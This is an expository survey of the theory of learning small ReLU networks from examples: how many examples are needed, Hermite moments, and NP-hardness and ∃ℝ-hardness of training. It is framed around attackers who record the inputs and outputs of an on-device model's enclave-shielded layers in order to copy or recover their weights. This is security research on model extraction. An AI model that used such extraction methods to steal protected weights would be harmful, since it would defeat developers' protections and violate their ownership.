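# Learning Small Neural Networks from Examples: How Much Data It Takes and When It Is Computationally Hard

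## The learning problem: a hidden network seen only through its inputs and outputs

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function. The resulting numbers, called activations, are the input to the next layer. Learning a network from examples means constructing a function that gives nearly the same outputs, using only observed inputs and outputs and not the network's weights. Computational learning theory studies how many examples and how much computation this takes. Most theorems on this problem concern small networks, with one or two layers of hidden units, and some basic questions about them stayed open until late 2026.

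The problem arises in practice when developers try to protect AI models that run on users' own devices. Developers put models on phones, vehicles and other equipment to meet privacy, latency and bandwidth requirements, according to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026). The device's owner can then copy the weights. One defence is a trusted execution environment, an isolated hardware enclave whose contents even the operating system cannot read. But running a whole model inside an enclave can make it up to 50 times slower, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023). Designers therefore keep part of the model in the enclave and run the rest on an ordinary graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues sorted the published schemes by what they shield: the layers near the output, the layers near the input, the weights of largest magnitude,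 randomly chosen intermediate layers, or only the nonlinear steps. One scheme they tested shielded only the final classification layer, and another shielded a random fifth of all layers.

We call the layers inside the enclave the shielded block. Its weights are secret, but its inputs arrive from the unprotected processor and its outputs go back there, so an attacker who controls the device can record both. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the attacker can use these records to recover or imitate the block. If the block is a single linear layer, the attacker solves a system of linear equations for the weights; with d input coordinates, d + 1 input-output pairs in general position are enough. If the block contains several layers with nonlinear steps between them, the attacker trains a replacement network by regression, adjusting its weights until its outputs match the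 recorded ones as closely as possible.

Li, Zhang and colleagues expect such a replacement to behave much like the original, and conclude that the enclave must mask the activations it sends out. The strongest mask they review adds random numbers to the activations and later subtracts their effect. It works only if the computation outside the enclave is linear, and the correction must be computed in advance, which takes about as much computation as the layer itself. Where activations cross the boundary unmasked, the block's secrecy depends on how hard the regression is.

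### The network and the learner's task

The simplest block with a nonlinear step is a one-hidden-layer ReLU network:

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁ · x + b₁) + … + aₖ ReLU(wₖ · x + bₖ), where ReLU(t) = max(0, t).

Here x is a list of d numbers, where d is the input dimension. The network has k hidden units, and k is called its width. Each unit has a weight vector wᵢ, a constant bias bᵢ, and an output weight aᵢ. The unit contributes nothing on one side of a flat boundary in the input space, and its contribution grows linearly on the other. Many theorems set the biases to zero, and most assume the output is a single number, although a real block returns a vector.

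Deeper networks repeat the step. With two hidden layers, the first computes h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), the second computes g = ReLU(W₂h + b₂), and the output is a · g. Depth is the number of hidden layers, so this network has depth two.

The method for a single linear layer fails here because the recording does not include the inner activations, so the attacker does not know which units were active on each example. With that information, the output would again be linear in the unknown products of aᵢ with wᵢ and bᵢ, and solving equations would suffice. Without it, each example has up to 2ᵏ possible activation patterns for k units.

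What should count as success? The standard answer comes from Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Servedio (2025) surveys in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. In Valiant's version the labels are yes or no. The learner receives independent examples from some distribution and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a hypothesis that errs on at most a fraction ε of fresh inputs from the same distribution. For networks with numerical outputs, the fraction of errors gives way to the prediction error, the average squared difference between the learner's predictor h and the target network f:

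E[(h(x) − f(x))²] ≤ ε.

Reducing the failure probability δ takes few extra examples. In one algorithm from *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026), for example, the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. The main quantities are therefore d, k and 1/ε, and a learner is efficient if its running time is bounded by a polynomial in all three. Some papers bound the square root of the error instead, or measure the error relative to the size of f, so exponents from different theorems are not always directly comparable.

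### Four distinctions

A network that can be learned from a moderate number of examples may still take too much computing time to find. A learner could list every network of the right width, with each weight rounded to one of 100 values, and keep the one that fits the data best. A moderate number of examples may be enough to single out a good candidate, but with only 1,000 weights the list has 10²⁰⁰⁰ entries. For bias-free networks with positive output weights, theorists knew for years that polynomially many examples suffice, but every algorithm either needed more than polynomial time or relied on strong assumptions about the weights. In October 2026, *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues) gave a polynomial-time algorithm that avoids those assumptions, and Zheng published a polynomial-time algorithm for the same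 class that month.

Predicting the outputs is also a different goal from parameter recovery, which means finding the target's actual weights. Recovery is possible only up to changes in the weights that don't change the function. For example, in f(x) = 2 ReLU(x₁) + 3 ReLU(x₂), listing the two units in the opposite order changes the list of weights but no output. *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Chen, Dou and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares two sets of weights only after matching up the units in the best possible way. Similarly, since ReLU(ct) = c ReLU(t) for any positive c, the unit 3 ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) equals ReLU(3x₁ + 6x₂), so we can't determine from inputs and outputs whether the factor 3 belongs to the output weight or the weight vector. Authors usually remove this ambiguity by giving every wᵢ length one.

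Networks with different weights can also compute the same function in less obvious ways. Because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, reversing the sign of a weight vector changes the output only by a linear function, and the changes from several reversals can cancel. For example, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) equals ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) at every input, although the two networks have no weight vector in common.

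Near-coincidences cause more trouble in practice than exact ones. Diakonikolas and Kane (2023), in *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials*, consider ReLU(u · x) + ReLU(v · x) − ReLU((u + v) · x), which is zero unless u · x and v · x have opposite signs. If u and v are one degree apart and the inputs favour no direction, that happens on one input in 180. Always outputting zero therefore predicts this network almost perfectly, but recovering u and v requires the rare examples where the output is nonzero. For this reason, theorems on parameter recovery assume that the weight vectors are well separated or otherwise well behaved. Chen, Dou and colleagues call recovery "sufficient but unnecessary" for PAC learning, and an attacker who only wants a working substitute does not need it. Cryptanalysts often want the weights themselves. The attack in *Cryptanalytic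 Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026), for instance, recovers them from inputs that the attacker chooses.

A learner is proper if its predictor belongs to the same class as the target, and improper if the predictor can have another form or size. The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues is improper: it returns a linear function plus a combination of at most k absolute values, which is equivalent to a linear function plus up to 2k ReLUs. Zheng's algorithm for networks with noisy outputs returns a ReLU network with positive output weights and up to twice as many units as the target. These differences would not matter to an attacker, but a predictor too slow to run would. For this reason, Servedio counts the time to evaluate the predictor as part of the learner's running time. By this measure, one algorithm from 2020 for positive output weights is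 too slow, because its predictor is a sum of more than polynomially many ReLUs.

The last distinction is whether the outputs contain noise. In the noise-free setting, every output is exactly f(x) for some network f in the assumed class. With noise, the learner sees y = f(x) + ξ, where ξ is a random error that averages zero. The expected squared error of a predictor on such data is the variance of the noise plus the prediction error, so even a perfect copy of f has an expected squared error equal to the noise variance. In agnostic learning, a harder setting, the average outputs need not match any network in the class, and the learner's error is compared with that of the best network in the class.

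A shielded block computes a fixed function, so its recorded activations contain little randomness beyond rounding, provided that the attacker has guessed the right kind of network. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) proves a hardness result for outputs with a small amount of Gaussian noise, but leaves open whether some very fragile algorithm could succeed when the noise is exponentially small. Such algorithms exist for certain related problems, so a hardness result that assumes noise offers weaker protection for a block whose outputs are clean.

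### Gaussian inputs and the Hermite expansion

Valiant's model requires a learner to work for every distribution of inputs, but when the inputs can be strings of bits, learning even one hidden layer is hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. Theorists therefore fix a convenient distribution, nearly always the standard Gaussian, in which the d coordinates are independent with mean zero and variance one. This distribution is the same in every direction, so for an input x and any weight vector w of length one, w · x is a standard Gaussian variable. The theorems also need some limit on the size of the weights. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* that units with enormous weights can turn almost every Gaussian input into a string of bits, and the hardness results for bit strings then apply again.

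The activations that enter a real block are not Gaussian. If the previous layer ends in a ReLU, for example, they are never negative. An algorithm proved to work for Gaussian inputs may fail on these activations. Some hardness theorems hold beyond the Gaussian case, including those of Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, which extend to a broad family of symmetric distributions with independent coordinates.

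The Gaussian assumption helps mainly by allowing us to use the Hermite expansion. The Hermite polynomials h₀, h₁, h₂, …, one for each degree, are chosen so that the average of hₘ(G)hₙ(G) over a standard Gaussian variable G is one if m = n and zero otherwise. Any function with a finite average square is a weighted sum of these polynomials. The weight on degree m, called the Hermite coefficient cₘ, is the average of the function times hₘ. The squares of the coefficients add up to the function's average square, which is 1/2 for ReLU.

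| Degree | Hermite polynomial | ReLU coefficient | Share of ReLU's average square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 | 31.8% |
| 1 | t | 1/2 | 50% |
| 2 | (t² − 1)/√2 | ≈ 0.282 | 15.9% |
| 3 | (t³ − 3t)/√6 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | (t⁴ − 6t² + 3)/√24 | ≈ −0.081 | 1.3% |

Every odd coefficient above degree 1 is zero, including the one at degree 3. Diakonikolas and Kane obtain the coefficients by integrating by parts twice, which moves two derivatives onto the ReLU. The ReLU's second derivative is a spike at zero, so for m ≥ 2 the degree-m coefficient is hₘ₋₂(0) divided by √(2πm(m − 1)). This is zero for odd m because Hermite polynomials of odd degree vanish at zero. A nonzero bias moves the spike away from zero, and the odd coefficients are then generally nonzero.

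A learner can estimate these quantities from data, by averaging the output times a polynomial in the input. For a bias-free network with weight vectors of length one, the first averages are:

- E[y] = (a₁ + … + aₖ)/√(2π)
- E[yx] = (a₁w₁ + … + aₖwₖ)/2
- E[y(xxᵀ − I)] = (a₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + aₖwₖwₖᵀ)/√(2π)

The third line is a d × d matrix. Higher degrees give multi-way arrays, called moment tensors, which tensor methods use to estimate the individual wᵢ.

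Low degrees do not always suffice. Suppose a network has three units with output weight one and mutually perpendicular weight vectors in three dimensions. Rotating the three vectors together by a small angle around the direction of their sum leaves the sum unchanged. The matrix also stays the same, because it is a multiple of the identity for any perpendicular triple. The old and new networks therefore agree in all three averages above, and the degree-3 term is zero for both. But they are different functions, and the difference first appears at degree 4, where the ReLU's coefficient is small and the array has d⁴ entries to estimate.

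### What "hard" means

In this literature, a learning problem is hard if no polynomial-time algorithm solves it for every network in the class. Proofs of hardness almost always rest on an assumption, because nobody can yet prove outright that such problems lack fast algorithms. The usual proof is a reduction, a way to use a fast learner to solve another problem that experts believe is intractable. If that belief turned out to be false, the hardness result would lose its support. In 2022, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues used a problem from lattice-based cryptography to prove hardness in this way for noise-free networks with two hidden layers.

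The form of the predictor also matters here. Servedio separates results that rule out only learners with a particular kind of hypothesis, such as proper learners, from results that rule out every efficiently computable predictor. The first kind typically needs only assumptions like P ≠ NP. The second kind needs stronger, cryptographic assumptions, but it is the kind relevant to an attacker, who can use any predictor that works. The theorem of Li, Zadik and Zampetakis is of this second kind, and it rules out even a predictor slightly better than always guessing the average output.

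The definition requires an algorithm to succeed on every network in the class, so a class is hard if each fast algorithm fails on some of its members. Hardness proofs build those members deliberately, often by hiding a cryptographic puzzle in the weights. A hard class can still contain many networks that ordinary regression copies easily. Hardness also describes how running time grows as d and k increase without limit. It doesn't determine how many hours it takes to learn a block with 4,096 inputs, and an algorithm whose running time is exponential in k may be usable when k is five.

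## How many examples determine a small network if computing time is free

A learner with unlimited computing time can compare every network in the class with the data, so it can fail only if it has too few examples. The simplest way to estimate how many it needs is to count equations and unknowns, as for a single linear layer. For example, a ReLU network with 512 inputs, one hidden layer of 64 units, one output and no biases has 512 × 64 = 32,768 hidden-layer weights and 64 output weights, about 33,000 in all. Each example gives one equation, f(x) = y, so it takes about 33,000 examples to have as many equations as unknowns.

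Blocks in language models have far more weights, but each example also yields more numbers. Many of these models contain gated feed-forward blocks, which compute

g(x) = W₃(σ(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x),

where σ is the nonlinearity and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With 4,096 inputs and outputs and 11,008 hidden units, the three matrices hold about 135 million weights. The model applies the block separately at each token position, that is, to each word or word fragment of a text, and every position yields 4,096 output numbers. So 3 × 11,008 = 33,024 positions, or roughly 25,000 words of English, give as many equations as unknowns.

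Below this count, a continuous family of weight settings will usually fit the data exactly, and no method can identify the target among them without more information about the weights. Such information can lower the count. For example, if the block stores each weight in 4 bits and the attacker records each output number in 16 bits, each recorded number could in principle determine four weights, and the minimum falls to 8,256 positions.

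Reaching the count does not guarantee that the data determine the block, because some of the equations can be redundant. If the recorded inputs all lie in a 1,000-dimensional subspace, adding more inputs from that subspace does not reveal how the weights act on the other 3,096 dimensions (although an attacker who only needs predictions on similar inputs does not need this information). If a ReLU unit is active on one input in 1,000, only about 33 of 33,024 positions carry information about its 4,096 input weights. The equations are also nonlinear, so they may have several separate solutions, and the count does not provide a way to find any of them.

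### Exhaustive search and the capacity of a class

Suppose a learner searches exhaustively through N candidate networks, one of which is the target, and discards every candidate that gets an example wrong. A candidate that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs remains after n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that any such candidate remains is therefore at most N e^(−εn), which falls below 1 once n exceeds (ln N)/ε and shrinks exponentially as n grows further.

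The number of examples thus grows with the logarithm of N, while the running time grows with N itself. If each weight in the small network can take 256 values, ln N is about 182,000, and reaching an error rate of 1% takes about 18 million examples. But the list has about 10⁷⁹⁰⁰⁰ entries, and a computer that had tested 10¹⁸ candidates per second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

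If the weights can be any real numbers, the list is infinite, so theorists need another way to measure the size of the class. They usually use the pseudo-dimension P, which is the largest number of inputs for which we can choose thresholds, one per input, so that functions in the class produce all 2ᴾ patterns of values above and below the thresholds. For linear functions of d variables with a constant term, P is d + 1, the number of coefficients.

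Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that P is at most of order WL log W for ReLU networks with W weights and L layers, counting the output layer (so a one-hidden-layer network has L = 2). The proof fixes m inputs and varies the weights. The space of weights splits into regions in which each unit stays either active or inactive on each input, and within a region the outputs are polynomials in the weights, of degree at most L. Low-degree polynomials in W variables can produce only a limited number of sign patterns, which limits the total across all layers to roughly m raised to a multiple of WL. The class needs at least 2ᵐ patterns to realise every pattern on the m inputs, so m can be at most of order WL log W.

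Bartlett and colleagues also constructed networks whose pseudo-dimension is of order WL log(W/L), which nearly matches the upper bound. These networks store arbitrary bits as the binary digits of their weights. The first layer selects one stored number and the later layers extract its digits in groups, which is why depth adds capacity in the worst case. But the construction needs extremely precise weights, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a network.

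We can now get a sample size from the argument used for the finite list. Suppose all outputs lie between −B and B. To within a small error, a class of pseudo-dimension P behaves like a list whose logarithm is about P log(B²/ε). A candidate with a prediction error above ε looks nearly perfect on n examples with probability about e^(−cnε/B²), for some constant c. A least-squares fit therefore succeeds, up to constant factors, with

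n ≈ (B²/ε) · P log(B²/ε)

noise-free examples.

If the labels contain noise ξ of variance σ², the training errors of a candidate h and the target f differ by the average of (h(x) − f(x))² minus twice the average of ξ(h(x) − f(x)). If the first average is ε, the second typically has size σ√(ε/n), which falls below ε once n exceeds σ²/ε. The factor B² in the bound on n therefore becomes B² + σ², and n still grows roughly as 1/ε. In the agnostic setting, the general argument gives only a bound that grows as 1/ε².

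These guarantees are loose for any particular network. For the 512-input network with biases, the explicit formula of Bartlett and colleagues gives an upper limit on P of about 830,000, or 25 per weight. For an error of 1% of B², the sample size is then above 80 million before including constants and the logarithm, compared with 33,000 from counting equations. Much of the difference comes from covering targets that differ only on rare inputs. In the cancelling three-unit network of the previous section, when two weight vectors are a hundredth of a degree apart, the output is nonzero on only one input in 18,000. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that no finite number of examples is enough for every network if the error is measured relative to the size of f, and they instead limit the sum of the absolute output weights. With this limit, polynomially many examples are typically enough for any weight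 vectors, and the open question they identify is the running time.

### How width and depth enter

Width and depth affect the capacity bound mainly through the number of weights, and the bound is not exponential in either. A network with L − 1 hidden layers of width k has dk + (L − 2)k² + k weights, not counting biases. Doubling the width multiplies this number by at most four. Doubling the depth of an already deep network roughly doubles the number of weights, and since the bound also has a separate factor of L, it becomes about four times larger.

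Some other bounds grow exponentially with depth. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning*, Jeon, Zhu and Van Roy (2022) contrast bounds based on the number of parameters with bounds based on the product of the weight matrices' norms. A matrix's norm measures how much it can stretch a vector. The second kind of bound does not depend on width, but if each of ten layers can double a vector's length, the product is 1,024. Jeon and colleagues consider this exponential dependence inconsistent with experiments, and they use information theory instead.

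The basic information argument is short. Suppose the target's weights come from a known probability distribution, and the learner predicts with the average output of all possible networks, weighted by how probable each one is given the data. No other learner has a smaller average squared error, so this one is called Bayes-optimal. As long as it predicts badly, each new output tells it something about the weights. The examples can't reveal more information than the weights contain, so the learner can't go on predicting badly for long. In symbols, if I is the information about the weights in n examples, measured in natural-logarithm units,

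prediction error after n examples ≤ 2(B² + σ²) · I/n.

For 8-bit weights, I is at most 8W ln 2 at any depth. With real-valued weights, depth can affect how precisely the learner needs to know each weight, which usually adds a logarithmic factor.

### Sharper results for random target networks

The bounds so far give orders of magnitude. Physicists and mathematicians have calculated much sharper thresholds for targets with random weights and Gaussian inputs, in the limit where the width grows in proportion to d and the number of weights therefore grows in proportion to d². Most of these calculations use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that often gives exact answers but has not been proved correct in general.

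In this limit, even the best possible learner has a fairly large error when the number of examples is proportional to d. Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2023), in *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, found that kernel methods, which fit a linear combination of fixed features, already achieve this optimal error. With a number of examples proportional to d², neural networks can drive the error towards zero, while kernel methods can learn only a quadratic approximation of the target.

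Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, calculated the optimal error for one hidden layer whose nonlinearity is t² and whose output weights are all equal. Write κ for k/d. Without noise, the error reaches zero at

n/d² = κ − κ²/2 if κ ≤ 1, and 1/2 if κ ≥ 1.

This matches the number of independent unknowns. The network's output depends on the weight vectors only through the matrix w₁w₁ᵀ + … + wₖwₖᵀ. Rotating the k vectors among themselves leaves this matrix unchanged, which removes k(k − 1)/2 of the dk unknowns. For d = 512 and k = 64, the formula gives 30,720 examples, slightly below the 32,768 hidden-layer weights. With that many examples, the learner can predict every output but cannot recover the weights, because the rotation remains unknown. Maillard and colleagues found that with noise,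 the error declines smoothly, with no sharp threshold.

For other nonlinearities, the learner can also identify individual units. In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) found two phases for networks with one hidden layer. With few examples, the optimal learner learns certain combinations of the target's weights but not the weight vectors themselves. Above a critical value of n/d², its units start to align with the target's, which is called specialisation, and the error falls faster.

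The Hermite expansion explains the transition. The degree-m part of the target is an array with about dᵐ/m! distinct entries. A number of examples proportional to d² is enough to estimate the linear and quadratic parts, but not the parts of degree three and above. These higher parts act like noise until the learner finds the weight vectors, from which it can calculate all the arrays. Tanh has no quadratic part, so the optimal error stays flat until specialisation and then drops.

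In a longer study, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, extended the theory to several hidden layers and compared it with simulations. Some of the transitions are:

| Target network | Weights | Transition | Examples at transition | Examples per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, one hidden layer of width d/2, no noise | 0.5d² | Error reaches zero | 0.375d² | 0.75 |
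| Tanh, two hidden layers of width d/2, noise variance 0.2 | 0.75d² | Recovery of the second layer begins | about 2.8d² | about 3.7 |
| Tanh, one hidden layer of width d/2, output weights of two sizes, noise variance 0.1 | 0.5d² | Recovery of the units with small output weights begins | about 5d² | about 10 |

The last two rows include noise, so they don't contradict the equation count for clean outputs. In the last row, the learner recovers the units with large output weights first, because those units have more effect on the output. Barbier and colleagues also compared networks with one, two and three hidden layers of width d. They found that deeper targets needed more examples per layer, and that the layers nearest the input were the easiest to recover.

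Assuming Gaussian inputs may be less restrictive here than elsewhere in the theory. Barbier and colleagues also tested a one-hidden-layer tanh target on inputs produced by a random ReLU layer, which is closer to the situation of a shielded block. The optimal error was the same as for Gaussian inputs with the same covariances. The agreement was similar for small images of handwritten digits, except when there were few examples.

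### When enough data is not enough

These thresholds describe what an ideal learner could do. If an efficient algorithm needs more examples, or if none succeeds at all, there is a statistical-computational gap: the data determine a good predictor, but finding it takes too long. (How many more examples an efficient algorithm needs depends strongly on the nonlinearity.)

Restricting learning to polynomial-time algorithms sometimes adds little or nothing to the number of examples needed. For a single quadratic unit without noise, d examples are enough in principle, according to earlier results that Maillard and colleagues review, while a standard message-passing algorithm needs about 1.13d. Another polynomial-time algorithm closes this gap but does not tolerate noise. For wide quadratic networks, Maillard and colleagues' polynomial-time algorithm reached the optimal error in every case they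 examined. On noise-free data, ordinary gradient descent from a single random start had about twice the optimal error, and averaging the predictions from 64 starts brought the error close to the optimum.

The results were worse for ReLU and tanh. Barbier and colleagues tested a Monte Carlo sampler and Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, on targets with one hidden layer and output weights that were all equal or took only a few values. Both methods quickly reached a plateau, where the sampler's averaged predictions had the same error as an ideal learner that has not specialised. Adam's error was close to this for tanh but about twice as large for ReLU. The number of steps needed to leave the plateau grew exponentially with d, even with enough examples for an ideal learner to do much better. Training a network with 500 hidden units on a target with 100 lowered the error at Adam's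 plateau, but Adam still got stuck. For Gaussian output weights, the tests did not settle whether the problem is hard.

With two hidden layers and equal output weights, the sampler recovered part of the first layer and then stalled before recovering the second. As d grew, Adam stalled before recovering either layer.

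## Why fitting the training set can be NP-hard and what that leaves open

Even with enough examples, a learner still has to find a network that fits them. The usual approach is to fix a width k and search for the weights with the smallest squared error on the recorded data. Theorists call this the training problem. Given n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), the task is to choose the weights of a width-k network f to minimise

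(f(x₁) − y₁)² + … + (f(xₙ) − yₙ)².

In the training problem, the pairs can be any list of numbers, and only the error on that list counts, whereas the learning problem involves a distribution and fresh inputs. The training problem is NP-hard in general, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm that solved it for every list could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no such algorithm exists.

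Training even a single ReLU can be NP-hard, but only if no weight vector fits every example exactly. When some weight vector w does, each positive label gives an equation, w · xᵢ = yᵢ, and each zero label gives an inequality, w · xᵢ ≤ 0. Linear programming solves such systems in polynomial time. When no perfect fit exists, finding the weights with the smallest error is NP-hard, as Manurangsi and Reichman (2018) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)*. Their proof starts from the Set Cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets in a given collection that together contain every element. Each set becomes an input coordinate, and a weight of −1 on that coordinate means that the set is chosen. Some examples add a large error if an element is left uncovered, and others add a small fixed error for each chosen set. The smallest possible error is then proportional to the size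 of the smallest cover. Even getting within a large factor of the smallest error is NP-hard.

With two or more units, training is NP-hard even if a perfect fit exists. Manurangsi and Reichman proved this for two units, and Goel, Klivans and colleagues proved it for every fixed number of units k ≥ 2 in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020). The perfect-fit case is closer to the shielded block, whose outputs are clean.

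### A reduction from colouring

The proof for clean labels builds on a 1998 reduction by Van Vu, which is short enough to give here for two units. Take a set of vertices and a list of triples of vertices. Can we colour each vertex red or blue so that no triple has only one colour? This problem is NP-hard. To turn it into a training problem, use one input coordinate per vertex and two kinds of example:

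- for each vertex, an input with 1 in that vertex's coordinate and 0 elsewhere, labelled 1
- for each triple, an input with 1 in its three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, labelled 0

Suppose ReLU(w · x) + ReLU(u · x) fits all of these examples. For each vertex v, the label 1 means that w or u has a positive entry at v. Colour v red if w does, and blue otherwise. For each triple, the label 0 means that the three entries of w add up to at most zero, so they can't all be positive, and the same is true of u. So no triple is all red or all blue.

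Conversely, a valid colouring gives a perfect fit. Let w be 1 on red vertices and −2 on blue ones, and let u be the reverse. A few additional examples force both output weights to be positive, which rules out other ways of fitting the data with a negative output weight. An algorithm that always found a perfect fit when one exists would therefore solve the colouring problem, because we could run it and check whether its network fits.

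### Low dimension and more than one output

An algorithm published in 2018 by Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee finds the best weights in polynomial time if the input dimension d and the number of units k are both constants. It tries every activation pattern the units can have on the whole data set. Once we fix a pattern and the signs of the output weights, finding the best weights is a convex problem. A flat boundary can split n points in d dimensions in only about nᵈ ways, so k units have at most about n^(dk) patterns. For the network with 512 inputs and 64 units and its 33,000 examples, however, this bound is about 10¹⁴⁸⁰⁰⁰.

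Fixing only the input dimension d or only the width k does not make training much easier. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that training is NP-hard with just two inputs if the width can grow, even when the question is only whether a perfect fit exists. They also proved that this question is W[1]-hard in d for a fixed width of four, which is strong evidence that the exponent of n has to grow with d. Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality*, had already proved W[1]-hardness for a single ReLU with inconsistent labels. Training is easier when a perfect fit exists and the network computes a convex function, as every network with positive output weights does. For this case, Froese and Hertrich gave an algorithm whose running time is 2^(O(k²d))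 times a polynomial.

A real block returns a vector, and with two outputs the training problem probably gets harder. With one output, the size of each output weight can be absorbed into the unit's weight vector, so the equations for a given activation pattern are linear. With two outputs, each unit has two output weights but only one weight vector, so products of unknowns remain. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) proves that training is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This problem is called the existential theory of the reals, and its complexity class, ∃ℝ, contains NP and is widely believed to be larger. The theorem holds even for networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of ReLUs. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*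 (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) had proved an earlier version for specially designed networks with some connections missing.

In the proof by Bertschinger and colleagues, the slope of the network's function along a stripe of the input plane represents an unknown number X. Data points where stripes cross enforce equations like X + Y = Z. Because the two outputs share the units' boundaries, the proof can also enforce X · Y = 1, and these two kinds of equation can express any polynomial system. As a result, some whole-number data sets can be fit perfectly only with irrational weights. For nonlinearities such as the sigmoid, as *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) also notes, it is not clear that any algorithm can always decide whether a given error is achievable.

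Data recorded from a shielded block should not require irrational weights, because the block's own finite-precision weights fit the data up to rounding. Finding such weights can still be NP-hard, but the extra difficulty of ∃ℝ comes from requiring an exact fit to data that no finite-precision network produced. Bertschinger and colleagues leave open whether approximate training is in NP.

### Why hard training does not imply hard learning

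If the input distribution is uniform over the training set, a learner that returns a width-k network with small enough prediction error has solved the training problem. Goel and colleagues therefore conclude from the hardness theorems that, under the usual assumptions, no efficient proper learner for these networks succeeds on every distribution. An attacker can avoid this conclusion in two ways.

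First, the attacker doesn't have to handle every input distribution. In the colouring reduction, the inputs are lists of zeros and ones that encode a particular set of triples. Gaussian inputs don't encode anything like this, and a trained model's activations weren't chosen to encode a colouring problem.

Second, the attacker's network can be wider than the target. With as many units as examples, it is easy to construct a perfect fit for any labels, as long as no input appears twice with different labels. We choose a direction u along which the inputs all have different positions u · xᵢ, and sort the examples by position. We give every unit the weight vector u and use the biases to place one unit's boundary just before each example. The first example's output then depends only on the first unit, the second example's output on the first two, and so on, so we can set the output weights one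 after another to match every label. But this predictor uses only one direction of the input and will usually fail on new examples, so a perfect fit is not enough for learning. In practice, though, networks only moderately wider than the target often learn it. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) gives another polynomial-time algorithm for fitting the data when the first layer is wide enough.

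Accepting a small error also makes training easier. If all inputs and weight vectors have length at most one, an algorithm by Goel and colleagues gets within ε of the smallest average squared error in time 2^(O(k⁵/ε²)) times a polynomial in d and n. It draws a random sample of about k⁴/ε² examples, a number that does not depend on d, and tries every activation pattern on it. If a perfect fit exists, the exponent falls to about k³/ε, up to logarithmic factors. For fixed k and ε, both running times are polynomial in d and n, but the exponents are too large for practical use. With k = 5 and ε = 0.1, k⁵/ε² is 312,500.

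### Lower bounds that count examples

In 2008, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed that the standard kinds of proof can't use NP-hardness to rule out improper learners as well, unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on top of NP, collapses. Most theorists consider such a collapse very unlikely. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) got around this barrier by limiting the number of examples as well as the running time.

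The construction defines one function for each logical formula φ with N variables. If the input contains φ and a position i, the function returns the i-th bit of an encoding of φ's first satisfying assignment. On all other inputs it returns zero. The encoding is an error-correcting code, so a learner can reconstruct all of it from most of its bits. A learner with unlimited computing time needs only a constant number of examples, because one informative example contains φ and the learner can then find the assignment by exhaustive search. With a number of examples proportional to N, learning is fast because the examples include most of the encoding's bits.

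Learning from only about log N examples is hard, because a fast learner would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, whatever form its predictor takes. To solve a formula φ, we could write down log N random inputs containing φ and run the learner on each of the N possible ways to label them. If φ has a solution, one labelling is correct, and the learner's predictor then reveals an assignment that we can check.

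This result is about artificial yes-or-no functions, not ReLU networks, and the problem stops being hard once the learner has about N examples. An attacker who can record activations for as long as the device runs will probably have enough data.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Several of these papers also proved more precise lower bounds on running time, which require a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Most of these bounds relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(cN) for N variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula made of three-variable clauses has a satisfying assignment.

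OpenAI announced on October 26, 2026 that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that the model's algorithm takes time 2^(O(N log log N/√log N)), times a polynomial factor. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than N, which is enough to contradict ETH. A computer-checked proof in the Lean language covers a slightly weaker bound that also refutes ETH, and Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards.

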